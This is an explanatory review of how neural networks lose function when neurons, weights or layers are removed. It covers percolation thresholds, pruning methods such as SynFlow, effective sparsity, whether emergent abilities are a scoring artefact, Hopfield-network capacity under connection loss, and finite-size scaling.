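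The threshold depends on the network's width and depth. Devlin and Sanders show that if width grows faster than the logarithm of depth, a very deep network almost certainly keeps a path after any fixed share of its neurons below 100% is removed. If width grows more slowly, removing any fixed share almost certainly cuts every path. The threshold approaches a value between 0 and 100% only when width grows in proportion to the logarithm of depth. If W = c ln L, where W is width and L is depth, the threshold is the removed share p = e^(−1/c). With c = 10, a network needs 69 neurons per layer at a depth of 1,000 and 138 at a depth of a million, and the threshold is close to 90% at both depths. Real networks are far wider than this. A 32-layer network would have to be only five or six neurons wide to have an even chance of keeping a path after 50% of its neurons were removed.

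Removing single weights is harder to analyse, because a cut can run through several layers at once. Devlin and Sanders give bounds for this case:

(1 − 2^W p^(W²/4))^(L+1) ≤ chance of a path ≤ (1 − p^(W²))^(L+1)

The upper bound is the chance that no pair of neighbouring layers loses all W² weights between them. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the bounds imply that the network has an even chance of staying connected when somewhere between 99.93% and 99.99998% of the weights are removed. The usual criterion for a giant component, one onward link per node, would put this point near 99.98%. The width that gives a threshold between the extremes is even smaller, since it grows with the square root of the logarithm of depth.

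Devlin and Sanders developed this analysis to study dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons or weights at each step. If no path through the network remains, the network can't learn anything about the data from that step. For networks without biases, they prove that the weights then don't change, so a deep and narrow network may need an enormous number of steps to move away from its initial weights. They leave open the empirical question of whether practical architectures are deep and narrow enough to show the effect.

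Transformers resemble the model even less, because their residual connections keep a path open even if a layer loses every neuron. If all 32 layers were removed, the input would still reach the output stage, unprocessed. Removing neurons, heads or layers therefore can't disconnect a transformer, though it can ruin its performance. *QTALE* (2026) explains that deleting a layer may do little harm because the layer's output closely resembles its input, but that accuracy typically drops significantly once more than about 20% of the layers are gone.

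### What the graph leaves out

A network needs an open path from input to output to respond to its input, but this is a very weak requirement. If NETtalk lost 79 of its 80 hidden neurons, there would still be a path from letters to sounds, but all 26 outputs would depend on a single number, the output of the remaining hidden neuron.

Percolation theory, as Artime and colleagues describe it, treats every component as either present or removed. This leaves out the size and sign of a neural network's weights. A weight of 0.0001 counts as a full link, as does a weight of 5. Sign matters because contributions from different paths can cancel. Suppose two neurons receive the same signal and pass it on unchanged, one to the output with a weight of +1 and the other with a weight of −1. The output is always zero, even though two paths lead to it. Deleting one of the neurons makes the output respond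 to the input, whereas in percolation deleting a node can never improve a connection.

Even with the same links, whether a network works also depends on the size of its signals. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, removed the smallest weights from trained image classifiers in a single step, with no fine-tuning. Each neuron then adds up fewer terms, so its signal varies less from one image to the next. These networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales signals using the average and spread recorded during training. After pruning, the recorded spread is too large, so the rescaling leaves the signals too small, and the next layer shrinks them further. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only 7% remains at the end, and the network can barely tell its inputs apart. One network with 90% of its weights removed put more than 99.4% of its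 test images into a single class.

They repair the pruned network by running 6,400 images through it, measuring the new averages and spreads, and substituting those for the old ones. This changes no weights. The table shows the effect on MobileNet, an image classifier with a thousand classes and an original accuracy of 72.0%.

| Weights removed | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after re-measuring |
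|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 67.8% |
| 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 43.4% |

In every row, the two networks have exactly the same graph. With 80% of the weights removed, one performs at chance and the other classifies more than 40% of images correctly. A larger classifier, ResNeXt-101, went from under 4.1% accuracy to 78.9% with 80% of its weights missing. No measure of connectivity could account for that difference. Signal size explains only part of the loss, because MobileNet at 80% still falls almost 29 points short of its original accuracy.

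A graph of a network's connections also doesn't show what each layer computes. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced how language models answer multiple-choice questions. The model can't yet predict the right answer in the earlier layers, which they call the silent phase, but it can after a sharp transition. Deleting layers that come after the transition had minimal impact, while deleting layers from the silent phase made performance collapse immediately. The residual connection keeps a path open in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the deleted layers compute. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* offers a hint that small image classifiers can also fail while still connected. Their outputs were not yet completely uniform when accuracy reached its floor,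 which suggests that some paths from input to output remained.

Finally, dense neural networks have no hubs in the ordinary sense, because every neuron in a fully connected layer has the same number of links. Artime and colleagues explain that networks with nearly equal degrees respond similarly to random failures and targeted attacks, since the best-connected node has hardly more links than the average one. Taken literally, the theory would predict that targeting neurons is no worse than removing them at random. But Qin's group wrecked a language model by silencing three neurons that had no more links than thousands of others.

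A hub in a neural network therefore needs another definition. One option is to add up the sizes of a neuron's weights, which is easy but ignores their signs and how often the neuron is active. Another is to switch the neuron off and measure the effect. This comes closer to measuring importance, but it loses the main advantage of the percolation formulas, which need only a count of links. Link counts become informative again after heavy pruning has made them uneven. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* found that pruned networks could still learn after their links were shuffled in a way that preserved each neuron's number of links, while random networks of the same size could not.

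### When a missing layer does end function

A pruning algorithm can disconnect a network by removing every weight in one layer while many remain in others. The network then can't be trained, and the accuracy it can reach drops suddenly. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied this failure, known as layer collapse, in networks that they pruned before training.

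In principle, a network of N weights in L layers can shrink until each layer has a single weight left, a compression of N/L. Ten million weights in 16 layers could become 16 weights, or 625,000 times fewer. Most algorithms disconnect the network much earlier, and which layer goes first depends on how they choose weights:

- Random pruning takes the same share from every layer, so the layer with the fewest weights empties first.
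- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network. Untrained networks usually start with smaller weights in wider layers, so the widest layer empties first.
- SNIP and GraSP, two methods that score weights by their estimated effect on training, empty the layer with the most weights.

Tanaka and colleagues trace the last result to a conservation law. For a broad family of such scores, the total is the same in every layer of a simple fully connected network. If the total is 1, the average score is 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.00001 in a layer of 100,000. An algorithm that ranks all weights together and deletes the lowest-scoring ones will therefore remove all the weights in the large layer while the small one is nearly intact.

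Their own algorithm, SynFlow, scores a weight by the paths that run through it. For each path, it multiplies the absolute values of the weights on it, then adds up the results. It removes the lowest-scoring weights a few at a time, over 100 rounds, and recalculates the scores after each round. As a large layer thins out, fewer weights share the same total, so their scores rise and the algorithm starts removing weights from other layers. The last weight in a layer would have the entire total as its score, which protects it while lower-scoring weights remain elsewhere. Tanaka and colleagues prove that an algorithm with these properties avoids layer collapse whenever possible, provided it removes little enough in each round.

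On VGG-16, an image classifier without residual connections, SNIP fails at a compression ratio of 100 and GraSP at 1,000, while SynFlow still performs better than chance at 100,000. Layer collapse is the clearest case in which the percolation picture holds for neural networks, because the loss of connection itself causes the failure. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a simple remedy, a rule that keeps a minimum number of weights in each layer. *CoNNect* (2025), another pruning method, makes preserving connectivity one of its axioms.

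### Counting only the weights that still work

Even when every layer keeps some weights, many of them may lie on no path from input to output. A neuron with no incoming weights can't pass on information about the input, and one with no outgoing weights can't affect the output. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, therefore distinguish direct sparsity, the fraction of weights removed, from effective sparsity, which also counts the remaining weights that are disconnected. In their smallest example, an algorithm removes 11 of 21 weights and disconnects five of the other ten, so direct sparsity is 52% and effective sparsity is 76%.

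The gap can be much wider. LeNet-300-100, a classifier of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs, connected by 266,200 weights. Vysogorets and Kempe removed 99% of these weights at random, a compression of 100, but the effective compression was about 1,000, so roughly nine in ten of the remaining weights did nothing.

This follows from the layer sizes. About 10 of the 1,000 weights into the output layer survive, so only about 10 of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer still connect to an output. Those 10 neurons keep about 30 incoming weights, which come from about 28 neurons in the first hidden layer. Those 28 have about 215 incoming weights from the image. So of the more than 2,600 weights that remain, only about 250 lie on a path from the image to an output.

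SynFlow shows practically no such gap. A weight that lies on no path has a score of zero, so the algorithm removes it in the next round. This gives SynFlow an advantage in comparisons that use direct sparsity. On LeNet-300-100, it clearly beats SNIP and GraSP by that measure but does worse than both when Vysogorets and Kempe count only working weights. The measure also affects where a network seems to fail. A removal curve plotted against direct sparsity might show LeNet breaking down at 99% when 99.9% of its weights had stopped contributing.

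Effective sparsity matters most in extremely sparse networks. It can be computed with a single pass, with every input set to 1 and every weight replaced by its absolute value, which finds the weights that lie on no path from input to output. In convolutional image classifiers, effective sparsity diverges from the fraction of weights removed only after more pruning, because a group of weights connects each pair of neighbouring units and the connection survives until the whole group is removed. Vysogorets and Kempe suggest that residual connections may have let ResNet-50 withstand more magnitude pruning before it disconnected.

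Up to a compression ratio of about 100, random removal did as well as more elaborate methods when it left the same number of weights in each layer as they did. In that range, the number of weights left in each layer seems to matter more than which ones are left. At higher compression, the pattern of connections began to matter in some networks.

### A percolation model of learning

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, also used percolation to explain how abilities appear during training. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The models mastered the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, their accuracy at matching verbs to subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to perfect. Their accuracy at matching descriptions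 to entities stayed a little above the 10% chance level until around 10,000 steps, then climbed to between 30% and 35%. Memorising the pairs in the training text could have produced 20% at best, so the models must have worked out some pairs they had never seen.

The percolation model applies to this last stage. Its nodes are entities and properties, and a link joins an entity to a property if the two have appeared together in the training text. If the text says that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer walks, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall", and a model could infer that lawyers can be tall. With few links, such chains are short and rare. A giant component forms when the number of links reaches about:

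√(number of entities × number of properties)

For this language, that is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million pairs. The transition is continuous, so the model predicts a point where learning starts to speed up rather than an instant jump in ability.

The theory predicts that with four times as many properties, the speed-up should come after twice as much training. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found that the speed-up shifted as predicted. The prediction failed on a closely related task, unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions. There, four times as many properties delayed the onset about eightfold, which they could not explain, and the relationship changed again when they doubled the number of entities.

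A model of how a network acquires an ability does not necessarily describe how the network loses it. The nodes in this graph are things mentioned in the text, so deleting a neuron removes none of them. One neuron may help with thousands of pairs, or with none. The links also matter mainly during learning. Once the network has learned to group lawyers with other people, it may store that as a single general fact and no longer need the chain of examples it learned from. The network learned grammar first and descriptions last, but which of them fails first under damage depends on how the weights store each one and how many spare copies there are. Researchers would still have to remove neurons and measure what remains to find out how many the network can lose.

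## Can the measurement make gradual damage look sudden?

Many common scores give an answer either full marks or none, so a network that gets slightly worse with each neuron removed can appear to lose an ability all at once. This is a serious objection to reports of sudden failure, though it explains fewer of them than one might expect.

### The arithmetic of exact answers

Suppose a task calls for a 20-token answer that counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

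| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token drops by 19 percentage points, while the share of right answers drops by 81 points. The number of wrong tokens rises in direct proportion to the error rate per token.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about growth in model size. They questioned "emergent abilities", skills that smaller language models lack and that seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. They collected answers to arithmetic problems from four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Under exact matching, the ability to add four-digit numbers appeared suddenly. When they scored the same answers by edit distance,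 the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, exact matching and multiple choice accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported. They also produced the effect deliberately in small image classifiers, whose accuracy rose smoothly but which seemed to gain a sudden ability when success meant getting several images right in a row.

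Small test sets make this worse. A model that gets 80% of its tokens right produces about one perfect 20-token answer in 87, so it will score zero on a 50-question test more often than not. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

They did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and other researchers have found some that remain when the score is changed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. He also argues that people often want exact answers, since 37 is not a useful answer to 15 + 23. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice tests. The probability of the right option began to improve only after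 the training loss fell below a certain level. The graded measure therefore shows a threshold, but as a change in slope rather than a jump.

### What carries over to removal

Exact matching also distorts the curve when components are removed. As a model grows, its exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. Removal reverses this curve, so the score drops sharply with the first small errors and then levels off near zero. Exact matching can therefore make a decline steep, but it can't produce a long plateau before a sudden drop unless accuracy per token also barely falls at first.

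Multiple-choice scoring can produce the plateau. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 70%, which falls by one percentage point for each 1% of the network removed, while three wrong options share the rest equally. With 44% removed, the right option has 26% and each wrong one has 24.7%, so the model still gets full marks for the question, but just past 45% it gets none. If all the questions in a test start with a similar lead for the right option, the score stays flat and then collapses, whereas if the leads vary widely, the score slopes down because the questions fail at different points.

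The argument about growth also relies on the fact that loss usually falls smoothly as researchers train larger models. Loss may not rise smoothly as they remove components, and there is no comparable law for removal. Perplexity itself jumps when they remove a few critical neurons. Experimenters therefore have to measure a graded score alongside the all-or-nothing one.

### Two scores for the same pruned models

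Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, did this for seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. They pruned whole blocks of neighbouring layers, choosing each block by how little it changed the signal passing through it. For a block of n layers, the procedure was:

1. Run sample text through the intact model and record the list of numbers x that enters each layer at the last token.
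2. For every possible starting layer ℓ, compute the angular distance between the list entering layer ℓ and the list entering layer ℓ + n.
3. Delete the n layers with the smallest distance and feed the input of the first deleted layer into the first layer after the gap.
4. Optionally "heal" the model with light fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

The distance is the angle between the two lists, divided by π:

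d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n) / (|x_ℓ| |x_(ℓ+n)|) )

The distance between the lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Healing took 5,000 training steps on 164 or 328 million tokens and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the 25% chance level. The drop came at about 20% of layers removed for the two Qwen models, 25% for Phi-2, 35% for Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% for the three Llama-2 models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed a similar pattern. But after healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and almost linearly through the points where accuracy dropped. For Llama-2 70B, it kept rising slowly until at least 80% of the layers were removed.

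Gromov and colleagues note that this result agrees with the scoring argument. However, they also measured the loss before healing the model by fine-tuning, and found a "somewhat sharp(ish) transition to random guessing" at about the same fractions as the accuracy cliffs. A graded score was therefore not enough to make the decline smooth. The loss changed smoothly only after healing, which barely moved the accuracy cliffs. They leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the one in accuracy.

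Part of the answer may be that the two measures use different material. Loss on web text averages over every token, and few of those tokens depend on the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests. If one token in a thousand depends on a skill, and the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 5, the average rises by only about 0.005. Healing also trains the model on the same kind of text used to measure the loss. In the appendices to the preprint *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), training fewer added weights in Mistral 7B generally improved its MMLU accuracy but worsened its loss on web text.

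The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation either, because two multiple-choice tests gave different curves for the same model. Llama-2 70B kept its MMLU accuracy until nearly half its layers were removed, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, fell from the first removals. So did its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Their experiment shows that a pruned model can keep its score on one test while losing accuracy on another, but it doesn't establish that the sudden drop is an artefact of scoring.

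### Later comparisons

A cleaner test keeps the questions fixed and changes only the score. Shi and colleagues came close to this by measuring the decision margin, which is the model's score for the right option minus its score for the strongest wrong one, averaged over questions. As they deleted layers one at a time from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the final margin kept falling until it dropped below zero and stayed there, and accuracy collapsed. This fits the multiple-choice arithmetic well, although the margin's fall may still include one large drop.

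Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to a structural failure rather than a gradual loss of information. Fine-tuning results offer some support for their view. Fine-tuning partly restored Llama3-8B with 37.5% of its layers removed, but with one more layer removed (40.6%), it could not bring the margin above zero.

*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same contrast between tasks and loss. Question-answering accuracy in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B fell to near chance almost immediately after 20% pruning, while log-perplexity in LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B worsened almost linearly. The accuracy and perplexity results come from different models, so the comparison is weaker than Gromov's.

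Graded scores can also make a model look sturdier than it is in use. A model can rank four options correctly and still be unable to write out a solution. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that layer pruning seemed much less harmful when models were scored on the likelihood of given answers than when they had to write their own. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that a substantial gap between written answers and classification tasks remained even at a moderate pruning level of 25%.

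### How the removal is done and drawn

The signal that replaces an ablated neuron can change both the shape and the height of the curve. Pochinkov and colleagues tried several replacement signals in the attention neurons of Mistral 7B, which had an accuracy of 60% before ablation.

| Replacement signal | Accuracy, 50% ablated | Accuracy, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% | 11.7% |
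| Its average value | 49.7% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Its value on random characters | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| Its value on machine-generated text | 17.9% | 4.1% |

When zeros replace the removed components, most of the loss comes after the halfway point. When values from generated text replace them, the model loses 42 points over the first half of the removals and only 14 over the next 40%. The same model therefore appears to fail late or early on the same task, depending on the replacement values.

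Pochinkov and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of harm. Ablation removes the information a neuron supplied, and it may also give later layers a value they rarely receive. Most attention neurons rest near zero, so replacing their output with zero disturbs later layers little, whereas a value from unrelated text adds misleading information. The choice of replacement value mattered much less in their image classifier, where zero, average and most common values gave statistically indistinguishable results.

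The amount removed at each step limits how sharp a drop anyone can detect, and a whole layer is a large amount. Gromov and colleagues place the drop in Llama-2 70B between 40% and 50% of layers removed, a range of eight layers.

The choice of axes can also make gradual damage look sudden. Removing 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the weights leaves a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of them. If a network loses 20 points of accuracy with each tenfold reduction, its accuracy seems to drop suddenly at the right-hand edge of an ordinary graph, but it falls in a straight line if the axis shows the remaining weights on a logarithmic scale. Plotting perplexity instead of loss can also make the damage look sudden, because a loss that rises evenly through 2, 4, 6 and 8 becomes a perplexity of 7, 55, 403 and 2,981.

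### Averages and scores below chance

Averaging can hide sudden failures. Ten networks might each fall from 90% accuracy to 10% in a single step, the first when 41% of its neurons have been removed, the next at 43%, and so on up to 59%. Their average accuracy would fall by only 8 points at a time.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern as models get larger. The researchers trained small transformers on addition from 200 random starting points at each size, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing exact-match score with one based on loss, so exact matching had not created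 the split.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that averaging over a mixture of easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even if performance changes more smoothly within each group.

Random guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, so a score near zero usually means that the model no longer gives valid answers. Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on text that included few multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models scored close to 0% on MMLU because they failed to handle the format. A model that names a valid option only a fifth of the time, and picks that option at random, would score 5%. This score doesn't show whether the model's knowledge is intact or gone.

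*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes a related fault in models for mathematics and programming. After neuron pruning, some models gave the correct answer but then failed to stop writing. The experimenters counted these answers as correct and recorded the fault separately. Stricter marking would have made the models appear to break down earlier.

A model can score at chance without guessing randomly. Shi and colleagues found that heavily pruned models chose the same option for most questions, regardless of what was asked. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, this also gives a score of about 25%.

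### What a claim of abruptness needs

A claim that a capability fails abruptly, in the strict sense of a discontinuity, should meet four conditions:

1. A graded measure of the same task, such as the probability of the right answer, drops along with the all-or-nothing score.
2. The removal steps are small enough to show how wide the drop is.
3. The drop appears in individual runs, across several trained networks and several random orders of removal.
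4. In larger networks the drop keeps its height but takes up a smaller share of the removals.

The first three are enough to establish a steep fall or a threshold in networks of a given size. A discontinuity also requires the fourth, which is hard to test by removing layers because even in an 80-layer model, each layer is 1.25% of the depth. Removing neurons or weights allows much finer steps.

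## How do small networks fail when they are taken apart step by step?

Deleting whole layers from a large model gives a coarse curve of performance against the amount removed. In a small network, researchers can delete a few weights at a time and repeat the experiment on many copies, so they can see the curve's shape near the point of failure. One kind of small network is simple enough to solve mathematically, and it fails abruptly.

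### A memory that physicists can solve

John Hopfield proposed his model of memory in 1982. A Hopfield network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and every neuron has a connection (a synapse) to every other. A memory is a list of N states, and a simple rule stores a set of memories in the connections:

weight between neurons i and j = (1/N) × sum over all memories of (state of i × state of j)

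To recall a memory, the network starts from a partly wrong copy of it. Each neuron adds up its weighted signals and takes the state +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. The neurons keep updating until their states stop changing. If the copy was close enough, the network ends in the stored memory or very near it.

Memories interfere with one another. When the network is in one memory's state, that memory pushes each neuron towards the right state with strength 1, and the other memories add a random push whose variance is the load α, the number of memories divided by the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons and 500 memories, α is 0.05 and the typical random push is 0.22, so only about four neurons in a million get pushed the wrong way.

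As a network stores more memories, they interfere more with each other. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) describes a calculation by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky for very large networks. Up to a load of about 0.14, the network recalls its memories with a small share of neurons in the wrong state. Past that load, the share jumps to one half, no better than guessing. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (Bhattacharjee and Martin, 2025) gives the limit more precisely as 0.138 and mentions a later calculation that raised it to 0.144.

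### Deleting connections adds noise

The same jump occurs when connections are removed and the number of memories stays fixed. Suppose a fraction c of the connections survives random deletion. The signal from the recalled memory shrinks in proportion to c, but the interference is a sum of random terms, so its typical size shrinks only in proportion to √c. With half the connections gone, the signal falls to 50% of its original strength and the interference to 71%.

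Sompolinsky's theory of 1986 treats random deletion as added noise in this way. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada (2013), in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, give the amount. Random deletion has the same effect as multiplying every weight by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of (1 − c)/c, which is 1 when half the connections remain and 3 when a quarter do. The state in which the network settles then follows from three equations:

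m = erf( m / (√2 σ) )

U = √(2/π) × exp( −m² / 2σ² ) / σ

σ² = α / (1 − U)² + α(1 − c)/c

Here m is the share of neurons in the right state minus the share in the wrong one, and erf is the error function, which comes from the bell curve. σ is the typical size of the noise, and U measures how strongly the neurons respond to a small change in their input. The first term of σ² comes from interference between memories, which feedback amplifies, and the second comes from the missing connections.

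The capacity is the largest load at which the equations have a solution with m above zero. It is 0.138 for the intact network and 0.087 after half the connections are deleted at random. A network of 10,000 neurons could hold about 1,380 memories before the damage and 870 after.

The last column below shows the removal curve we get by solving the equations for a load of 0.05. The middle column uses Bhattacharjee and Martin's formula for a single update, starting from a perfect copy of the memory.

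| Connections deleted | Neurons wrong after one update | Neurons wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 77% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| 78% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 90% | 7.9% | 50% |

The memories vanish when 77.4% of the connections are gone. Just before that point, more than 94% of the neurons still settle in the right state. The equations describe an infinitely large network, so the drop is a discontinuity in the strict sense. Mimura and colleagues also simulated a network of 3,000 neurons, with memories in which only a tenth of the neurons were active, and the results agreed well with their theory.

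The number of errors after a single update (middle column) rises slightly with each deletion, with no jump at 77.4%. The jump appears only when the network feeds its output back into itself. A neuron in the wrong state then sends wrong signals to its neighbours, which causes more errors at the next update. Below the threshold the errors level off, but above it they multiply until no trace of the memory is left. The coupled power grids in Buldyrev's model collapse for a similar reason, although their failures spread by disconnecting nodes.

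With 77.4% of the connections deleted, no neurons are cut off in the 10,000-neuron Hopfield network, and each still has about 2,260 links. The giant component would survive until neurons had only about one link each, at roughly 99.99% deletion. Percolation theory therefore gives the wrong threshold for this network and the wrong kind of transition, since the giant component would shrink to nothing without a jump.

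The fewer patterns the network stores, the more connections it can lose before recall fails. At a load of 0.087 it survives the loss of half its connections, at 0.054 the loss of three quarters, and at 0.004 the loss of 99%. At lower loads, recall also degrades more before it fails, so the final jump is smaller. In the lightly loaded network, about 18% of the neurons are already wrong just before recall fails, compared with 3% at a load of 0.087.

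Which connections are deleted also matters. According to the equations, deleting the weakest half reduces the capacity only from 0.138 to 0.131. With 99% deleted, a network that keeps its strongest connections can hold nearly six times as many memories as one that keeps a random selection.

All these figures assume that each deletion removes the connection in both directions. Sompolinsky explains that if it removes only one direction, a large network never settles completely, though its activity can stay close to a memory when the imbalance is small.

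A Hopfield network can lose an ability in a true jump while its wiring remains connected. Sompolinsky attributes the jump to the strong nonlinearity of the neurons and the abundance of feedback. Ordinary image classifiers don't have that feedback, because signals pass through each layer once, so experiments are needed to determine whether they also fail in a jump.

### Pruning a classifier in 5,000 steps

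In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, the physicists Pesce, He and Caldarelli removed weights from two small classifiers in very fine steps. One had four fully connected layers and the other had five convolutional layers. Each learned two datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Both datasets have ten classes. The unpruned networks reached these accuracies:

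| Network | MNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, fully connected | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| Five layers, convolutional | 99.1% | 92.5% |

The researchers removed the smallest weights first, in 5,000 equal steps, and fine-tuned the network after each one. Each step removed 0.02% of the original weights, so removing the last 1% took 50 steps. Up to 98% of the weights could be removed with minimal loss of performance. On MNIST, the fully connected network then collapsed with less than 1% of its weights left. On KMNIST, its accuracy declined earlier and more smoothly, with a sharp collapse when about 1.2% of the weights remained. The convolutional network showed the same contrast between the two datasets.

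This is a clear threshold in the sense that a long flat stretch is followed by a fall. But the fall looks steep partly because the axis shows the percentage of original weights left, and going from 2% to 1% removes half of the remaining weights.

Pesce and colleagues also tracked how evenly the network spread its answers over the ten classes. This measure, the prediction entropy, is 2.30 when the network uses all classes equally and zero when it gives every image the same label. They fitted both accuracy and prediction entropy with the power law that physicists use for continuous transitions:

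measured quantity ∝ (p − p_c)^exponent

where p is the share of weights remaining and p_c is its critical value. The exponent describes how the quantity approaches its floor, as β does for the giant component. They read the results as a second-order transition, which is another name for a continuous one, so their "sharp transition" does not mean a jump. For the fully connected network on KMNIST, random fluctuations were too large to give a reliable exponent. The formula also needs some care with accuracy, since it falls to zero at p_c while a ruined ten-class network still scores about 10% by guessing.

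Without fine-tuning, performance degraded rapidly and the critical behaviour was no longer clear. The experiment therefore shows how small a network can get and still relearn the task from its remaining weights, rather than how much damage a trained network can take. The weights barely changed during most of the pruning, then changed strongly near the collapse, most of all in the final layer.

The random subnetworks of equal size that could not learn had started from the same initial weights. Many of their remaining weights may not have been on any path from the input image to the output, as in Vysogorets and Kempe's randomly pruned digit classifier.

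### Removing neurons in training and in testing

Pan and colleagues did not fine-tune their digit classifiers after the damage. They varied the share of neurons switched off in training separately from the share switched off in testing. On each pass through the network, they switched off a new random selection of neurons and scaled up the remaining signals to keep the average strength the same. Each result is an average over 20 training runs, with 100 random selections per run.

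They sorted the outcomes by how the test loss depends on the number of training images, D:

loss ∝ D^a

In the phase called eumentia, a is negative, so more data improves the network. In dementia, the network has learned the task but loses so many neurons in testing that a is positive and more data increases the loss. In amentia, training has failed because too many neurons were off, and a is close to zero. For example, with 70% of the neurons off in testing, networks were in dementia if fewer than about 25% had been off in training, in eumentia between about 25% and 70%, and in amentia above 70%.

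The boundary between eumentia and dementia moves with the training method:

| Neurons off in training | Boundary, neurons off in testing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% (±2) |
| 20% | 73% (±4) |
| 30% | 77% (±4) |
| 40% | 81% (±4) |
| 50% | 83% (±3) |

Networks trained with some neurons missing perform better when neurons are later removed. The number of neurons and links can't explain the difference, because the wiring is the same in every row. Disconnection isn't the cause either. Even in the narrowest networks, with 50 neurons per layer, the chance that a 60% removal empties a layer is less than one in ten billion, according to the path-survival formula.

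Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to the 10% chance level, but too gradually for Pan and colleagues to use it to locate the boundary. They used the crossing of the loss curves instead, which may reflect the networks' confidence as much as their ability. In the dementia phase, more data raised the loss but hardly changed the accuracy, so the networks may have been giving about as many wrong answers, but with more confidence.

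An average over 2,000 measurements could also hide sudden failures in individual networks. Pan and colleagues found that the accuracies follow a bell curve deep in the dementia phase, with no sign of two separate groups. This result doesn't apply at the boundary, where a split between working and failed networks would be most likely.

### How to recognise a real transition

Finite networks never have a perfectly sharp threshold, so their curves are always somewhat rounded. A decline with no threshold might also produce a rounded curve. Physicists tell the two apart by finite-size scaling, which compares systems of different sizes.

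The method relies on the correlation length, the distance over which one part of a system influences another. At a continuous transition in an infinite system, this length grows without limit as the threshold approaches. A finite system can't contain correlations longer than itself, so its curve becomes rounded where the correlation length reaches the system's size. Larger systems follow the infinite curve closer to the threshold before that happens. In an ordinary continuous transition, the rounded region narrows as a power of the size L:

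width ∝ L^(−1/ν)

The test has three steps:

1. Measure the removal curve at several sizes and look for a point where the curves cross.
2. Measure every point's distance from the crossing, and multiply it by L^(1/ν).
3. Look for a value of ν that makes all the curves fall on top of one another.

If the curves do not sharpen with size, the decline is a smooth crossover, however steep it looks.

Pan and colleagues applied this test with the number of training images as the size. The ordinary formula brings their curves roughly together, but only if ν is very large, about 8 or more. With a ν of 8, the transition sharpens so slowly that halving its width would take 2⁸, or 256, times as many training images.

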